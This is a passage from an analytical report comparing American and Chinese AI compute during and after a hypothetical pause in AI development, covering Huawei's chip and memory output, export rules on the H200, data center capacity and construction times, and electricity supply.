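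SemiAnalysis's forecast for domestic HBM was close to Epoch's later estimate of 240,000 chips, though the newer chips carry less memory each. Its forecast for the total was wrong, mainly because Huawei designed a chip without HBM, the 950PR, but also because the foreign stockpile lasted longer than expected. SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for running leading models at scale. Huawei built the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt before it starts to answer. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little traffic to and from memory, so slow memory does less harm.

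CXMT has grown faster than expected too. The 2025 report forecast that it would reach 490,000 wafers of DRAM a month in 2030, but the firm's analysts now expect 500,000 by the end of 2028. Forecasts of Chinese output may therefore be too low if they assume that Huawei will keep its current designs or that memory makers will keep their current pace.

Chips built for prefill, such as the 950PR, could take over customer traffic during a restart, as China's H20s could. But a cluster of 950PRs would be poor at training, because training constantly moves data between chips and memory.

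### Projections for 2028 and 2030

| Case | Huawei's yearly output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with smuggled HBM at ten times domestic supply | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to approach 100 million H100e in 2028. The 1% figure leaves out chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, so it is closer to a minimum than a forecast. Another 750,000 of those chips would add 380,000 H100e, but Huawei's published plans to 2029 show no sign of more of them.

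The heavy smuggling case assumes that export controls on memory largely fail. It would take more than $40 billion of HBM in a single year, which Epoch calls implausible. Even then, Nvidia would make nine times as much compute.

In its 2030 case, Epoch assumes that China's memory makers will process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and devote 30% of them to HBM. The number of HBM wafers would then be 18 times the end-2026 level. Other forecasts put China's total at 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month. Epoch describes its calculation as rough, partly because it had to guess the specifications of the chip Huawei will sell in 2030.

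By 2028, memory would no longer be the main obstacle. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and does 2.7 times as much computing with each gigabyte. Its new chips therefore have nearly 200 times the total computing power of Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM. By 2028, the memory gap shrinks to 11 to 1, but the gap in computing per gigabyte grows to 9 to 1 as Nvidia moves to faster chips, so Nvidia's overall lead is still about 100 to 1. Doubling China's HBM would double Huawei's output, but only to about one-fiftieth of Nvidia's.

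H100e measures arithmetic speed, but Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth often limits inference more than arithmetic does, so H100e understates these chips' value for serving customers.

### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The training version is coming three quarters ahead of Huawei's published schedule (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

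This affects Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's best chip in 2027 will be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's, which matches the ratio of Rubin's speed to the 950's. The 960 should be twice as fast as the 950, so the gap in 2027 would be nearer 9 to 1 once it ships. Huawei's total compute output might barely change, though, because if a chip with twice the speed also needs twice the memory, the same supply of HBM makes only half as many chips.

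Huawei appears to be selling every chip it can make. Peddie reports that the company admitted at its September conference that supply couldn't keep up with demand. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that demand at home was too high for large-scale exports, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. He also claimed, without giving figures, that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. None of this suggests that Huawei is making many more chips than Epoch estimates.

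Huawei connects more chips per system to make up for each chip being weaker. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips so that any two can communicate at full speed. Huawei plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips in the last quarter of 2026 and 15,488 a year later. Distant chips in these systems share slower connections, and Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well a large training run would perform on them.

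In the longer term, Huawei hopes to stack processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It has begun with phone chips, whose small size keeps yields tolerable. If 70% of the phone dies work, about half of all two-die stacks will work, before counting bonding errors. With dies of 800 square millimetres and the same density of defects, about 1% of stacks would work. The first Ascend chip to use the technique is due in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chip should use stacked dies in 2028, on a much denser TSMC process.

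### American supply

The United States designs most of the world's AI chips but depends on Asian factories to make them. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, and its advanced packaging determines how much silicon fits into each chip. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States.

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, called TPUs and Trainium, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia's prices and delivery schedules, but they still depend on TSMC and the same three memory makers. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will use 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028, which leaves a growing share for Google, Amazon, AMD and others. If those buyers got half as much computing power from each gigabyte as Nvidia does, they would add about 11 million H100e in 2026, bringing that year's total to about 34 million. The world's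 cumulative total would then be about 2.7 times its end-2025 level, close to the tripling in 2025, so the assumption of half seems reasonable.

Not all of these chips will go to American companies. If the five American tech giants received the same share of the 2026 output as they hold of existing compute (71%), they would get about 24 million H100e. China's chip makers would produce about 1.1 million. The five companies' advantage in new chips would therefore be about 22 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 in existing chips.

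A war or blockade around Taiwan could remove most of this advantage, because SMIC could keep making chips while TSMC's customers received none. Even so, at the 2026 rate China would need about 11 years to go from 1.8 million H100e to the 14 million that the five companies owned at the end of 2025.

Memory is the American side's more immediate problem. Wang and colleagues estimate that the world's DRAM makers will fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by roughly 10% to 15% in 2027, and that the shortage could last through 2028. Nvidia is considering as little as 192 gigabytes of memory for its Rubin Ultra chip, which early reports said would have a terabyte. That would let Nvidia build more chips from the same memory supply, though each would hold less of a large model.

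Demand for the finished chips exceeds supply. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that November's restrictions on data centers that serve Chinese customers could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the restrictions would not affect its overall revenue because of its backlog of orders, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, other customers will buy most of the chips that Chinese-linked customers can't.

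### Export rules and the H200

China can also add American chips to its own, though the legal supply has almost stopped. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip now two generations behind Nvidia's best. A January 2026 rule let the Commerce Department consider applications case by case, under conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Sales to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The United States also collects a 25% tariff on the chips as they pass through the country. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

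Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the three months to 25 October 2026. On 17 November, Kress said the company had stopped shipping them and expected no further sales. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips in China, but the Trump administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

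Beijing was already blocking most deliveries because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Several large internet companies have received about 10,000 H200s each. Reuters reported that about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so those chips amount to 600,000 H100e, more than half of what China's own chip makers will produce in 2026. Letting them in would increase the compute inside China by about a third.

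The 600,000 figure is uncertain. Even at $20,000 each, half the price Epoch assumes for Nvidia's current B300, the chips would cost $12 billion, or five times Nvidia's sales of these products in the latest quarter. Perhaps Nvidia booked many of the sales in other quarters or hasn't yet been paid for them, or the reported figure is too high. If the chips are there, they could reach Chinese data centers sooner than any newly made ones. American export law already treats Hong Kong as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), so the main obstacle is Beijing, which would have a strong reason to let the chips in if the pause collapsed.

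The Commerce Department's November rule, which also restricts renting, is meant to close other routes. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. A similar requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Foundries and packaging plants worldwide need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips, unless the designer is on an approved list or meets set criteria. That should make it harder to repeat what Huawei did at TSMC through Sophgo. The rule took effect on 19 November, but the department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised unspecified countermeasures.

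### Raising output when a pause ends

If chip production continued during the pause, neither country would need to restart its factories. When the pause ended, both sides would be receiving chips ordered months earlier, at their existing rates. At 2026 rates, Nvidia produces as much computing power in two weeks as Huawei does in a year.

Neither side could speed up chip production much within a few months. New memory factories take years to build, and the additions due by 2028 are largely set. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together plan to add capacity for about 105,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2026, 200,000 in 2027 and 315,000 in 2028. CXMT plans to add about 85,000, 70,000 and 80,000 in the same years.

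China's best option for a quick increase is to switch existing CXMT lines to HBM. CXMT should have capacity for about 350,000 DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2026. If Beijing ordered it to use half for HBM, and yields held up, Huawei could make about 2.8 million H100e a year, roughly an eighth of what Nvidia made in 2026. SMIC probably has enough wafers for the processors. But CXMT would need more equipment for stacking and for drilling connections through the dies, and the first additional chips would arrive at least five months after the first wafers. Chinese phone and computer makers would also lose much of their memory supply during a world shortage.

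During an open-trade pause, looser US limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could help China more than additional sales of finished chips. Beijing seems to agree, since it asked Washington to ease HBM controls during the 2025 trade talks. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM for all its advanced processor capacity, China could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about 4 million H100s. The current shortage would limit HBM sales, but after the deal broke down, China could keep whatever it had bought, as it kept the stacks it bought before the 2024 controls.

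After a hardware-freeze pause, both sides would wait about five months for their first new chips. If each then returned at once to its 2026 rate, then one year after the freeze ended Nvidia would have delivered about 13 million H100e and Huawei about 500,000. Both would probably take longer to return to those rates. During the freeze, memory makers would convert HBM lines to ordinary DRAM, and TSMC would sell its spare capacity to makers of phone and computer chips. Those customers might have contracts that TSMC couldn't break quickly.

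If a freeze covered only finished chips, companies could avoid this delay by stockpiling processor dies and HBM separately, then packaging them as soon as the freeze ended. Huawei has already done something similar, keeping its Ascend production going for two years with dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks in one month, which shows how quickly suppliers can act when they know a deadline is coming. Inspectors would therefore need to count processor dies and memory stacks as well as finished chips.

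A long pause could also slow the building of new factories, probably more on the American side. Nvidia's suppliers plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants by 2030 because they expect demand for AI chips to keep growing. If a pause made that growth doubtful, Nvidia's customers might cut their orders and memory makers might delay their plants. Memory makers have good reason to fear a slump, since Qimonda, once Europe's leading DRAM maker, went bankrupt in 2009 after prices collapsed. CXMT, which built its early technology on Qimonda's patents, lost money for nearly a decade and still had accumulated losses of about 36.7 billion yuan after its first profitable year, but its state investors never sold their shares. Chinese memory makers could probably keep building through a pause that scared off private investors elsewhere, although a few years of building would only begin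 to close a gap of 22 to 1.

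## Idle and unfinished data centers

Chips can train a model only in a building with enough electricity, cooling and network capacity. At the end of 2025, American companies probably owned most of the chips still waiting to be installed. China has nearly the opposite problem. Its local governments and startups built well over a hundred data centers in 2023 and 2024, and many then stood half empty.

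### What a training site needs

During training, all the chips work on the same model in step. Each one processes its share of a batch of data, and then they combine their corrections to the weights before starting the next batch, so one slow chip or cable delays all the others. A training site therefore needs tens of thousands of matching chips and a network that lets each server read another's memory directly. For inference, a few dozen chips can hold a whole model and answer customers on their own, so a company can serve users from a mixture of old and new chips at many small sites.

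Training is also vulnerable to interruptions. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, warns that a power fluctuation or network failure during a large run can waste a lot of compute and data. But when an inference site fails, other sites can serve its customers.

Many older buildings lack the cooling that frontier AI training needs. The first cluster at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has about 110,000 Nvidia chips drawing 210 megawatts, according to a company filing cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). That is about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, or 137 kilowatts for a rack of 72. China's official total is 13.73 million data center racks, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), but these are standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts. One rack at Colossus 2 draws as much power as 55 standard racks, so the national total is a poor measure of China's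 room for AI.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, wrote in April 2026 that clusters of 10,000 AI chips were still indispensable for training models with more than a trillion weights. The largest American sites had passed that size years earlier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes systems of more than 100,000 chips that use as much power as a medium-sized city.

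### China's underused capacity

In 2022 Beijing launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a program that encouraged companies to build data centers in western provinces, where power is cheap, to serve customers on the east coast. ChatGPT then set off a rush into AI. Companies and local governments announced more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024 and completed at least 150 by the end of 2024, according to TechRadar's summary of an MIT Technology Review investigation.

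The best-known utilization figure comes from a July 2025 Reuters report, cited by Developing Telecoms, of rates as low as 20% to 30%. MIT Technology Review cited local publications that put up to 80% of the new computing capacity idle. Both figures describe the worst cases, and they may rest on some of the same local reporting. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) gives an even lower utilization rate, under 5%, but it covers ordinary processors in privately held servers, so it is almost no help in estimating AI chip use. None of these figures is a national average for AI compute.

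Falling rental prices are firmer evidence of a glut. The monthly rent for a server with H100s fell from 180,000 yuan to 75,000, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data center contractor Introl.

Part of the problem was the sites' distance from the eastern cities, which slowed responses, according to Tom's Hardware. It also reports that state-owned enterprises, which developers had counted on as customers, bought less than expected. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an analysis published by an Australian think tank, attributes the problem to competition between local governments, speculative overbuilding and fragmented infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* reports that some sites were out of date before they were fully running.

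Remoteness would matter much less in a restart, because a training run has no customers waiting for a reply. Many of the idle sites were designed for large-scale training, according to Introl. They lost that purpose when smaller AI companies stopped training models from scratch and began adapting existing ones, typically DeepSeek's. Small size and mixed chips are greater handicaps for a frontier run. Moving a model from one maker's chips to another's can mean rewriting much of the code, according to CAICT, and Chinese sites use both Nvidia's CUDA software and Huawei's rival CANN.

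### Pooling the spare compute

Beijing has tried to pool computing power from the scattered sites. In 2025 the state planner began a nationwide assessment, and the industry ministry began working with the three state telecoms companies on a network that could sell surplus computing power, according to Malay Mail (2025). The ministry plans to introduce common standards and trading platforms by 2026 and connect most public compute across the country by 2028.

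By the end of 2025, the national platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities but could schedule only 110,000 petaFLOP per second, or about 7% of the official national total. That is probably about 110,000 H100e. Spread evenly over the monitored facilities, it would be about 100 H100e each, which is useful for inference but far too little for a frontier training run.

Training one model across several sites is difficult because they must exchange so much data. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, produces about 2 terabytes of corrections per training step. Sending them over a link of 400 gigabits per second takes 40 seconds. If the computing in each step takes 10 seconds, the chips would sit idle for 80% of the time. Letting each site train its own copy of the model and averaging the copies every hundred steps cuts the waiting to about 4% of the time. But the copies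 drift apart between averages, which wastes some of the computation, and the sites still need to run at similar speeds to finish together.

Chinese companies say connections between data centers are improving. Fang Lei, whose company DataCanvas rents out AI compute, told China Securities Journal that the yearly cost of a fast link had fallen from over a million yuan to 200,000–300,000, so a company building a model could use compute in two places together. He didn't say it could split one training run between them. Introl describes a research network that links 40 Chinese cities and is claimed to be 98% as efficient as a single site, but that figure means little without the model's size and the number of chips.

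Reinforcement learning suits scattered sites much better, because remote sites can send the model's attempts back as text, which takes very little space. The main site would only need to send out updated weights occasionally. Idle Chinese data centers could contribute to a restart this way even if none of them could host the main run.

### Rising demand in 2026

Customers have probably taken up much of the spare capacity reported in 2025. China's AI services processed about 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to government figures cited by CAICT. Tencent executive Tang Daosheng told China Securities Journal in June that the company's computing infrastructure had never been quite sufficient. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, less than planned,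 because it couldn't buy enough AI chips. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang, 2026) reports that an executive at Moore Threads, a Chinese chip maker, said in July that compute was in short supply. The executive has a commercial interest in that claim, but Tencent's account supports it.

Some sites are still idle. Dagong Credit wrote in June that temporary shortages and long-term idleness coexist. The city of Hohhot in Inner Mongolia still budgets 50 million yuan a year for vouchers that help companies pay for computing (Lian, 2026). Large companies want new chips in big clusters, but most of the leftover capacity is older chips or smaller clusters. A government planning a sprint should therefore expect to use it for little beyond inference and reinforcement learning.

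### Chinese sites large enough for a frontier run

China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips at the end of 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second* (2026). A cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs is equivalent to about 8,000 H100e, so 42 clusters of that size would total about 330,000 H100e. Some clusters are larger. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. Even if the claim is true, "training" may cover only some stages of building the model.

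The best-documented large site is Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot. It had an estimated 81,000 H100e in August 2026, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 by early 2028. Only two of its three zones have the cooling that AI chips need. A run of 10^27 FLOP, about 250 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, would take the whole campus about 16 months at 30% of its rated speed. Colossus 2 could finish the same run in about 20 days at 40% of its rated speed.

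DeepSeek plans a bigger site, of roughly a gigawatt, at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. According to TechNode (2026), it wants to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there for inference and has no current plans to train on them. At half an H100 each, those chips would equal about 80,000 H100e. They would also take half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. The schedule depends on Huawei's output, and The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* puts partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. The site could switch to training after a pause, but with those 950DTs it would have no more computing power than Horinger has now.

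### The largest American sites

Epoch AI estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. The power figures below cover only the computers, not the cooling.

| Site | Owner | Power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
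| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Together these five sites have about 4.9 million H100e. All of China would have about 2.9 million at the end of 2026, counting this year's domestic output. These estimates are approximate. About 80% of the power figures in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch. That list, from early November, still had Colossus 2 at 946 MW and New Carlisle in first place.

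A site's total capacity is also an upper limit on what one training run could use, because its buildings may not share a network and several companies may rent space there. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2. To use the whole site after a pause, a lab would have to move the others out or persuade the government to do so.

American companies have little idle capacity. The price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and chips for immediate rental had sold out, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

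### Building times

The fastest American projects began with an existing building. SpaceXAI built the first Colossus in 122 days inside a closed Electrolux factory in Memphis, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*. The 122 days probably cover only the first half of the installation, since Epoch AI records 100,000 H100 equivalents there in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025.

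Colossus 2 used an old warehouse. Workers began clearing land beside it in February 2025, and the first 239 MW were running by October, less than eight months later. By mid-June 2026 the site had 946 MW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) projected that it would pass a gigawatt, including cooling, in February 2026. It did so between April and June, two to four months late. Across the American sites in the same study, the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, based partly on projected dates.

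SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) tracked 138 American data center projects by satellite and found that, among those that broke ground, construction times had shortened by five months overall. SynMax sells this kind of data to planners.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, names construction speed as one of China's advantages, according to TechRadar's *'They can build a hospital in a weekend'*. The pace at Huawei's Horinger campus doesn't support that claim. Land clearing began in October 2023, the first AI building opened 20 months later with 42 MW, and the campus reached 170 MW after 34 months. That averages 5 MW a month, compared with about 61 at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Each Horinger building took about two years from the start of its shell to nearly full operation, and Epoch estimates 18 months for a similar one at Huawei's campus in Wuhu. Two Huawei campuses are too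 few to represent the whole country, and Huawei had little reason to hurry when it was short of chips to put in them. Chinese builders may well be faster at the construction itself, but the record so far gives no reason to assume that China could build a frontier training site faster than SpaceXAI did.

### What each kind of pause would leave standing

A pause that let production continue would allow both countries to finish the data centers they have started. The five largest sites Epoch expects by 2028, all American, would together have about 9.1 GW, twice as much as the current top five. The biggest, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 GW in the second quarter of 2028. In 2025, Epoch expected it to be finished by September 2027, so the other sites may also be delayed. If Fairwater reaches the 5 million H100 equivalents that Epoch projected, it could host a larger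 training run than any current site. Some sites will also have to wait for power.

China has planned more data centers than its current chip supply can fill. In Inner Mongolia, projects already operating account for only 7.46% of planned investment in computing, according to Trivium China (2026), which interprets the plan as a bet that Chinese chip production can grow fast enough. Buildings could still become a constraint, because Chinese chips need more room and power for the same work. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 0.84 at Colossus 2. At Horinger's ratio, housing a year of Chinese chip output at the 2026 rate would take about 2.3 gigawatts, or nearly 14 campuses of Horinger's present size. During a pause, China might benefit most from moving matching chips out of small sites into a few large ones.

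A hardware-freeze pause that banned installation would prevent that consolidation, leaving American companies with their big clusters and China with its scattered ones. If construction could continue, both sides would finish empty buildings, which would shorten a later restart, but it would still take months. Epoch AI assumes about 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, and allows three months for installing servers in a finished building at Horinger. With the five-month wait for new chips, even a fully prepared building might not reach full capacity until month eight. Until then, both sides would train mostly at the sites that were running before the freeze.

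Inspectors could check a ban on construction more easily than a ban on installing chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several ways to monitor an AI agreement, and Epoch finds that the cooling equipment on a large site is hard to hide. But the images don't show how many chips are in the racks, so a country could secretly fill a finished building with chips during a freeze unless inspectors went inside.

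## Electricity for a rapid restart

A company that moves running chips from serving customers back to training needs little extra electricity. The site's grid connection should already cover the chips' full rated power, whatever they are computing. Training makes power use fluctuate more because thousands of chips start and stop together, but the site can smooth these swings with batteries or software.

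New chips need new power. A common view is that China is short of chips while the United States is short of electricity. If the American shortage were bad enough, chips delivered during or after a pause would sit unused, and the 22-to-1 American lead in new chips would matter much less. Whether that would happen depends on how much power the chips use.

### Kilowatts per H100e

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), drawing over 10 gigawatts (GW). That is about 0.67 kilowatts per H100e for the chips alone. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* repeats the 10 GW figure without saying that it covers only the chips, so it is easy to mistake for the power a data center needs.

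Servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, and the building needs cooling, so a data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A separate Epoch AI estimate uses a multiplier of 2.5, which gives about 30 GW for all the AI chips sold through 2025, close to New York State's peak demand. Spread over 20 million H100e, that is 1.5 kilowatts each. Real consumption would be lower because chips seldom run at their maximum rating.

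The average hides large differences between systems. The table converts each system's rated speed into H100e and leaves out the building's cooling.

| System | Chips | H100e | Power | Kilowatts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 182 | 145 kW | 0.8 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (Ascend 910C) | 384 | 303 | 559 kW | 1.8 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 cabinet (Ascend 950DT) | 64 | 30 | about 100 kW | 3.4 |
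| Huawei Atlas 650E server (Ascend 950DT) | 8 | 3.2 | up to 14.5 kW | 4.5 |

The first two rows use figures from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and the last two use Huawei's own specifications. The 0.8 for Nvidia is consistent with the 0.84 at Colossus 2, and the 1.8 for the CloudMatrix is a little below the 2.1 at Huawei's Horinger campus.

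Huawei's newer chip, the 950DT, surprisingly looks less power-efficient than its older 910C. This is probably partly because the last row gives maximum power, which a server reaches only under full load. The 950DT also has faster memory, which draws power but doesn't add to the H100e count. Even so, a 950DT draws about as much power as a 910C in these systems and does a little over half as much arithmetic at the precision H100e measures. Huawei's shift to smaller dies saves silicon but seems to increase the electricity it uses per unit of computation.

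### One year of chips in gigawatts

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100e. Multiplying the H100e by the power per H100e, or the number of chips by the power per chip, converts these figures to gigawatts.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| By H100e | 1.6 GW (CloudMatrix rate) | 18 GW (GB200 rate) |
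| By chip | 2.3 GW (1.5–1.6 kW each) | 11 GW (1.9 kW each) |
| With 30% added for cooling and power losses | 2.1–3 GW | 15–24 GW |

For Nvidia, the first method's estimate is probably too high because it treats all of the year's chips as no more efficient than the GB200. The second method's estimate is too low because it gives every chip the power draw of those at Colossus 2, and the new Rubin chips will draw more. The 30% figure is an assumption.

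The chips Nvidia makes in a year need seven or eight times as much electricity as the chips Huawei makes in a year, and do 26 times as much computing. The other Chinese chip makers would add about a quarter to Huawei's figure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* estimates that American data centers of all kinds used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, an average of 21 to 26 GW. A year's output of Nvidia chips, running at full power, could use nearly as much.

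### China's growing supply

China generated 10,707 TWh of electricity in 2025 and the United States 4,670 TWh, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). Since 2019, China has added more than 2,500 TWh of annual generation and the United States 221 TWh. In average power, that is growth of about 48 GW a year in China and 4 GW a year in the United States.

At that pace, China adds enough electricity for a full year of Huawei's chips in about three weeks.

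Installed capacity overstates China's advantage. JPMorganChase cites a BloombergNEF forecast that China will add more than 3.4 terawatts of generating capacity by 2030, nearly six times the American total. Much of that will be solar and wind. A gigawatt of solar panels produces a gigawatt only in full sun and averages perhaps 0.15 GW over a year. A data center drawing 1 GW around the clock would need nearly 7 GW of panels, plus batteries or other power stations for the hours without sun. If China's new capacity averaged 20% of its rating, it would supply about 680 GW, still more than the current average output of all US power stations combined, about 530 GW.

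Coal keeps the supply steady when the wind drops, and *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) attributes most of the growth in China's power supply to it. The paper also argues that Chinese AI is short of silicon but has no power constraint, which is why Huawei could accept a system that uses 2.5 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's. Rui Ma, the founder of Tech Buzz China, reached a similar view after touring the country's AI industry. She told Fortune (2025) that people there consider power for data centers a "solved problem", but added that she isn't an energy expert, and her evidence was what insiders told her at meetings. The generation figures are better evidence, and they support her view.

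National totals don't show where power is available. China's best wind and sun are in the north and west, far from the coastal cities, so the country has built long high-voltage lines to carry power east. When the lines are full or local demand is low, wind and solar farms have to cut their output. A training site in Inner Mongolia, such as Horinger, can use the surplus power where it is produced. But a gigawatt site also needs its own substation and a reliable supply when the wind drops, so it could face shortages even in a region with a surplus.

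Power is also cheap in China. Data centers in Guangzhou, Shanghai and Beijing pay 7 to 9 US cents per kilowatt-hour, according to JPMorganChase. The state planner sets benchmark prices and lets them move by up to 20% either way, and state-owned utilities often absorb the cost of a surge. JPMorganChase compares an average of 8 cents in China with 18 in the US. The American figure looks closer to what households pay than to what a large data center pays, since power costs 6 to 8 cents in Dallas, though it costs 15 to 22 in Silicon Valley.

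Some Chinese local governments also give cheaper power to data centers that use domestic chips. At the average Chinese electricity price, Huawei's CloudMatrix uses about 15 cents of electricity an hour for each H100e, compared with 6 cents for Nvidia's GB200. Halving the price for Chinese chips would cut Huawei's figure to about 7 cents and nearly eliminate the difference. That could persuade a company to buy Ascends when both chips are available, but it can't increase the number of Ascends, which is limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory.

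Electricity could start to matter for China if its chip supply grew enormously. In Epoch's scenario with heavy memory smuggling, Huawei would make about 11 million H100e in 2028. At present efficiency, those chips would need 26 to 48 GW including cooling, which is between half and all of China's average annual growth in electricity supply.

### Getting a connection in the United States

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers and that the difficulty is delivering it. Grids are built for the few hours of highest demand, so on most days many power stations have capacity to spare. But the grid must also supply a new data center in those peak hours, unless the data center agrees to use less power then.

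Before connecting a large customer, the grid operator must check whether its lines, substations and power stations can carry the new load, and each request affects the assessment of the next. Much of the queue probably consists of projects that will never be built, because a developer can request power in several places and build in only one. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), a SemiAnalysis analyst estimated that requests totalled about a terawatt, nearly twice the average output of all American power stations.

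Equipment is scarce too. Large transformers now take years instead of months to arrive, and gas turbines and reciprocating engines are even harder to get, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*. A company that ordered them the day a pause collapsed would probably be training the model after its next one by the time they arrived.

China has some influence over this supply chain. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, in 2023 it processed 99% of the world's heavy rare earths, which are used in wind turbines and the magnets in data center cooling systems. If Beijing restricted exports after a pause broke down, American projects that had not yet bought their equipment would be affected first.

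### The Texas halt

Politics can quickly halt grid approvals for new data centers, as Texas shows. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center trying to connect to the state's grid and blocked further approvals until it was done. Data centers accounted for about 90% of the 474 GW of connection requests, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). The state's record peak demand is a little over 90 GW.

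ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, responded the same day. It suspended its first group study of large customers and stopped approving the start-up of data centers of 75 megawatts or more. According to Pillsbury, regulators later let ERCOT keep processing applications during the audit. But ERCOT said no large data center would get approval to come online until after the November elections, Inside Climate News reported in *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centers.

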